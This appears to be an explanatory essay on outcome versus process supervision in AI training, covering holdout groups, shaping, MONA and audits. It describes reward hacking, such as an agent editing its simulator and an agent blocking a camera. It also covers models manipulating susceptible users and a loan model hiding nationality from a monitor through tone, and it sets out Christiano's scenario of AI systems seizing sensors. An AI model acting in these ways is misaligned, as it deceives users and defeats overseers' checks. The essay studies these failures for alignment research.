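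A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group of people who stay on the old policy for months. It helps the team work out why a correction failed. If sales per long visit fall in both groups, the market has probably changed. If they fall only under the new policy, the policy has probably moved to cases where the proxy no longer works. The holdout also shows slow effects that a two-week test of each change would miss, such as a gradual loss of trust.

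A subscription service with a 90% renewal rate needs a holdout of about 7,100 people to detect a change of one percentage point, if everyone else is on the new policy. If the new policy raises the renewal rate by that much, the service loses about 71 subscribers by keeping the holdout off it.

The holdout should keep the old reward but still recommend new films and shows. Otherwise, the new policy will look good simply because the holdout's catalogue is out of date. The holdout has to run for at least as long as the outcome takes to appear, and it measures the combined effect of every change since it began. A team that wants to know which change caused the harm needs to start a new holdout group at each major refresh and keep the earlier ones running.

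## Does optimizing the outcome itself create new problems?

A system trained directly on an outcome can score well by changing the record of that outcome or the people whose reactions count as the outcome. Engineers can weaken the incentive to do this by rewarding each step on its merits, but they then need a judge who can recognize a good step, and they give up strategies that the judge doesn't understand.

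### What outcome rewards catch

Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores each step, such as a line of reasoning or a business decision, by whether it looks right at the time.

The main advantage of rewarding outcomes is that nobody has to know how to do the task. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of computer chips. Engineers can reward a layout program for low power use and a small chip without the detailed expert knowledge needed to judge each of its choices.

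Outcomes can also correct a judge's mistakes. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, its move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. A judge scoring moves one at a time would have given it a low score. Judges can also make the opposite error, such as approving code that then crashes.

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school math problems. They trained one version of a language model on its own solutions that had reached the correct answer, and another on solutions written by people. Each version then generated 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. Human raters also checked solutions with the right answer for wrong steps.

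| Supervision | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Steps | Reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers, through a reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Supervising final answers gave nearly as many correct answers and needed only five worked solutions, but more of the reasoning was wrong. The raters often disagreed about the reasoning, so the 12.4% reasoning error rate would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough.

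The model in the last row was trained on scores from a reward model that had learned only from final answers. That reward model's predictions matched human judgments of individual steps better than the final-answer labels it had learned from. In math, a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so checking the steps predicts the result well. Uesato and colleagues expect a weaker connection outside math. If manipulating a customer raises reported satisfaction, nothing teaches a model that predicts satisfaction to treat manipulation as an error.

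Even in math, a model trained on final answers can reach them through unsound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested a small model trained this way. It solved more competition problems when given more attempts. When solutions also had to have sound reasoning, its score was much lower and seemed to level off at around 64 attempts. Luck may explain part of the gap. If unsound reasoning has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer on each attempt, it has a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts.

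*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained to judge final answers generally got better at finding wrong steps too. Later in training, however, one Qwen model got worse at checking steps, even though it had rapidly improved at judging final answers.

There is also a theoretical case for learning from outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data covers the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes takes more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the task. That factor could still be too large for an advertiser with ten sales a month. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step task would need 10,000 times as much data.

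### Adding step rewards without changing the goal

Engineers can reward both steps and outcomes, but badly chosen step rewards change what the system learns to do. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that to avoid this, every action that is best under the step rewards must also be best for the outcome. Giving a sales assistant a point for each customer reply would violate this condition, because the assistant would earn more by asking ten small questions than by sending the contract.

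Potential-based shaping meets the condition by design. The engineer gives each stage a value Φ and adds a reward for every move between stages:

step reward = Φ(new stage) − Φ(old stage).

Over a whole sequence, the intermediate values cancel out. In the keyword example, where a lead's value is revised from $143 to $588 to $2,000, the system earns $143 for the form fill, $445 when the lead qualifies and $1,412 on the sale. If the qualified lead drops out, the system loses $588 and ends with zero, so its total reward depends only on sales.

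Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps assign credit but doesn't help specify the goal. If the recorded sale is the wrong target, shaping leads the system to it faster.

### Changing the measurement or the person

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, and it edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

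When the outcome is a person's satisfaction, the system can raise it by changing what the person likes. Suppose a viewer enjoys 60% of recommended documentaries and 40% of sensational clips, but after four weeks of clips would enjoy 90% of the clips. With one recommendation a week, documentaries produce 12 satisfying recommendations in 20 weeks, while clips produce 4 × 0.4 + 16 × 0.9 = 16. A system rewarded for this week's satisfaction would recommend documentaries, while one rewarded for the 20-week total would recommend clips and change the viewer's tastes. Here a longer horizon, which is the usual remedy for clickbait, creates the incentive to manipulate.

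Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied recommenders' incentive to change users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on past behaviour to predict, before anyone used a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences. They treated some changes as safe, such as those that would have happened anyway, and penalized recommenders for moving preferences outside that range. In simulations, this avoided manipulation while keeping users engaged. Outside a simulation, it is hard to decide which changes are acceptable, since a good teacher also changes people's tastes.

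Language models can learn to manipulate selectively. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others well. A spot check could miss this, because 50 randomly chosen conversations would include no susceptible user 36% of the time. Because the users were simulated, the study does not measure how many real people would be affected.

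Uesato and colleagues argue that process supervision removes the incentive to raise reward by changing people's preferences. If people rate each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it. The action may still influence them, but training doesn't favour it for that reason. The alternative is to penalize manipulation, which works only when someone can detect it.

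### Christiano's scenario

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) imagines a society that keeps correcting its AI systems with later outcomes and loses control anyway:

1. AI systems run factories, investments and defence. Their work becomes too complicated for people to judge, so people judge it by results.
2. Some results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist.
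3. People extend the horizon. Fraud discovered later earns a large penalty, corrected audits replace the original figures, and satellites and extra cameras check the reports. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year.
4. These repairs work, so visible failures become rare. But AI systems now build and run the sensors, the audits and the law enforcement, and people can't check them independently.
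5. Eventually the systems take over the sensors without leaving a trace in any report. The records show a perfect world, while people are dead or powerless.

Christiano describes this as a story in which alignment is harder, society is more competent and the result is worse than he expects.

The early steps are realistic. Companies already wait for refunds before counting a sale, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after users had noticed it. The move from the third step to the fourth depends on what the penalties teach. Suppose a fraud gains g, the chance of discovery is q, and discovery costs a penalty P. The fraud pays if

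g > q × P.

If the penalty is 20 times the gain, fraud has a positive expected return only when its chance of discovery is below 5%. Better sensors and higher penalties reduce the number of frauds that meet this condition, but any that remain are unusually hard to detect. The formula doesn't show that such frauds exist or that training would find them.

The story's ending needs stronger assumptions. The systems have to learn to make results look good to future reviewers, and Christiano acknowledges that they might learn something else. People also have to become unable to tell true warnings from false ones. They train some AI systems to look for danger, but those systems can always produce a frightening claim. If even one of these systems could demonstrate the danger in a way that people understood, people could act before the takeover.

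Christiano also thinks his story would be much less frightening if change were slower, because people would have more time to solve the problem. In the story, the world changes beyond recognition in about three years, and no country can stop alone without falling behind militarily. Christiano says little in the story about how much AI systems could help with alignment research, which he expects would be a huge effort by then.

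### How much would designers have to specify?

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues, introduced earlier, gives a lower bound on how much information a safe objective has to contain:

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × KL(safe level, baseline).

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable system could deliberately bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The safe level is the lowest acceptable average result. The baseline is roughly what a capable system would achieve for people by pursuing an unrelated goal. Both are on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, and KL measures how far apart the safe level and the baseline are.

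With a safe level of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about human preferences, but not an impossible amount. The researchers' estimate for their coding agent is far higher. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designers would need to describe millions or billions of them in case the first ones were out of reach. For the formula to give an estimate that high, the baseline must be enormously closer to zero than 0.01. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but whether it makes safe objectives impractical depends on quantities that are very hard to estimate.

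The basic version also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, but human values are more regular. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in the next. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. The researchers argue that this may help little, because a whole group can be as hard to reach as any outcome in it.

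The strongest reply is that the theorem covers an objective fixed in advance, while real designers can keep changing theirs. Marklund and colleagues agree that this should help. A system could receive feedback as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn what people want by observing them. They leave open whether this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. It could fail as in Christiano's scenario, where people keep updating the objective but rely on measurements that the systems can corrupt.

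### Supervising the work instead

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organization, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise process rather than outcomes wherever they can. First, the outcomes of a 30-year forecast or a new policy arrive too late to train on, so someone has to judge the reasoning. People already trust some work this way. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood each part and the plan, although nobody had launched one before. Second, a system can't gain by gaming an outcome measure that isn't used to train it.

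The method divides a long task into short ones that people can check. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could define the question, search for studies, check each one for relevance and bias, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. Human feedback can train each step separately.

In a mixed design, a business adviser could imitate decisions that look good to an expert beforehand, and use predicted long-term results only to choose between options that the expert rates about equally. A good predicted result then couldn't justify a decision that the expert would reject.

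Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training the whole system on its final result will almost always do better on any single metric. It also changes what the parts do, until nobody can understand them separately. End-to-end training replaced the early structured systems in both computer vision and language processing. They hope that process-based systems could resist this by rejecting changes that make their parts harder to understand. Someone who replied to their essay asks why a company under pressure to improve results would build in such a rule.

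Another objection is that a system with thousands of understandable parts may still be hard to understand as a whole. If so, a team with limited time for supervision might do better to spend it defining the outcome more carefully. The right choice depends on whether the work or the result is easier to check.

### MONA: planning only as far as an overseer can see

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a compromise for systems that act over many steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

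reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA instead favours the action with the highest

reward now + approval.

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. It has no incentive to take a step that sets up a later reward unless the overseer recognizes that step as useful.

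In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the model's code passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training doesn't favor the easy ones.

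The model trained the ordinary way earned a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept out of training. Both models had received the same rewards for each step.

In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries, which conveyed it through their tone instead. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary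 warned that she had very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality and scored about as well as was possible without it.

The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject of nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information.

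The third experiment used a simple grid in which a program had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The program could get a reward for both boxes by blocking the camera with one of them, and programs that planned further ahead were more likely to find this trick. A program that planned only one step ahead did the task properly if the overseer gave it a good forecast. When the forecast was poor, the program had to plan further ahead to do well, but the researchers could still find a planning horizon that was long enough for the task and too short for the trick.

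### What MONA costs

A system trained with MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's 37th move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. They don't recommend it for current systems and would improve monitoring first. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

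MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. A model trained with MONA still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. The language model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how well MONA would work on a task that takes days.

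Using real outcomes to calculate the approval can undo the benefit. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based each summary's approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The trained model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the fixed copy responded to this signal. Using a prediction market to set the approval could fail the same way, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward.

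This conflicts with the advice from the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where rating an assistant in hindsight made it more honest. The two methods address different problems. A lie about a television takes one step, and the customer can discover it after buying. MONA offers no protection against that lie if the customer believes it. But where a system can influence the outcome or who judges it, hindsight ratings reward it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues would rate actions by foresight and address single-step lies another way, because they consider these lies easier to detect. That may not be true of the shopping assistant's lies, since customers could not check its claims until they bought the product.

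### Well-being as a training target

Neither approach is a comfortable fit for well-being. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a romantic interest is just busy. Each reassuring answer is reasonable, but after weeks of them the person may have put off facing the truth. Judging the answers one at a time misses this, but asking the person later whether they regret how things went could reveal it.

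The cheapest option the researchers list is to score each answer on behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's view. A more expensive option is to train a model to predict how a conversation will eventually turn out. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their later results.

Anderson and colleagues also respond to four objections. One is that optimizing for users' immediate preferences is the right default because it makes assistants easy to use. They would keep that default and add an optional mode. Another is that follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive. They answer that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets no such scrutiny. They would still collect as little data as possible, and only from volunteers.

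A third objection is paternalism. In the proposed mode, people could choose how much the assistant challenges them, and the assistant would explain its disagreements and let people overrule it. The researchers admit that defaults and labels could still steer people. The last objection is that better product design would be enough, so the training need not change. The researchers reply that the design would constantly have to counteract a model trained to please.

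The most difficult objection combines two of these. If the reward is a person's later report of regret or progress, an assistant can raise it by lowering the person's ambitions or persuading them that a bad decision was right. A later survey might not reveal the harm, as with the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Being able to overrule the assistant or leave the mode doesn't help someone who sees no reason to do so.

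### Keeping some outcomes for auditing

One compromise is to train on some outcomes and reserve others for evaluation. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups with users for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Farquhar and colleagues similarly reserved separate programming tests for evaluation, and without those tests ordinary training would have looked better than MONA.

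Reserving outcomes for an audit does the most harm when outcomes are scarce. Suppose an advertiser has 120 sales a year and reserves 30 for the audit. The standard error of the conversion rate estimated from the training data rises from 9% to 11% of the rate. The audit's estimate has a standard error of 18%, so the audit can reliably detect only large errors. Reserving more sales would improve the audit but make the training worse.

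An audit also loses value each time a team uses it to make a choice. If the advertiser tries 20 equally good bidding systems and keeps the one with the best audit result, that system will look about 34% better than average by luck alone, so it needs a fresh audit. Even a pass-or-fail result affects the next version if engineers keep changing the system until it passes. To limit this, the team can run fewer audits or show the engineers only the verdict, not the individual cases.

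Reserving outcomes for an audit gives no protection if they come from the same corrupted source. Suppose an automated sales agent learns to mark doubtful deals as closed. A random quarter of the sales database will contain the same kind of false records as the rest, so the agent will pass. The auditor needs a measurement that the agent can't influence, such as bank payments or calls to customers. For an assistant that gives personal advice, the equivalent might be an interview by someone who knows what the user wanted before the conversations began.
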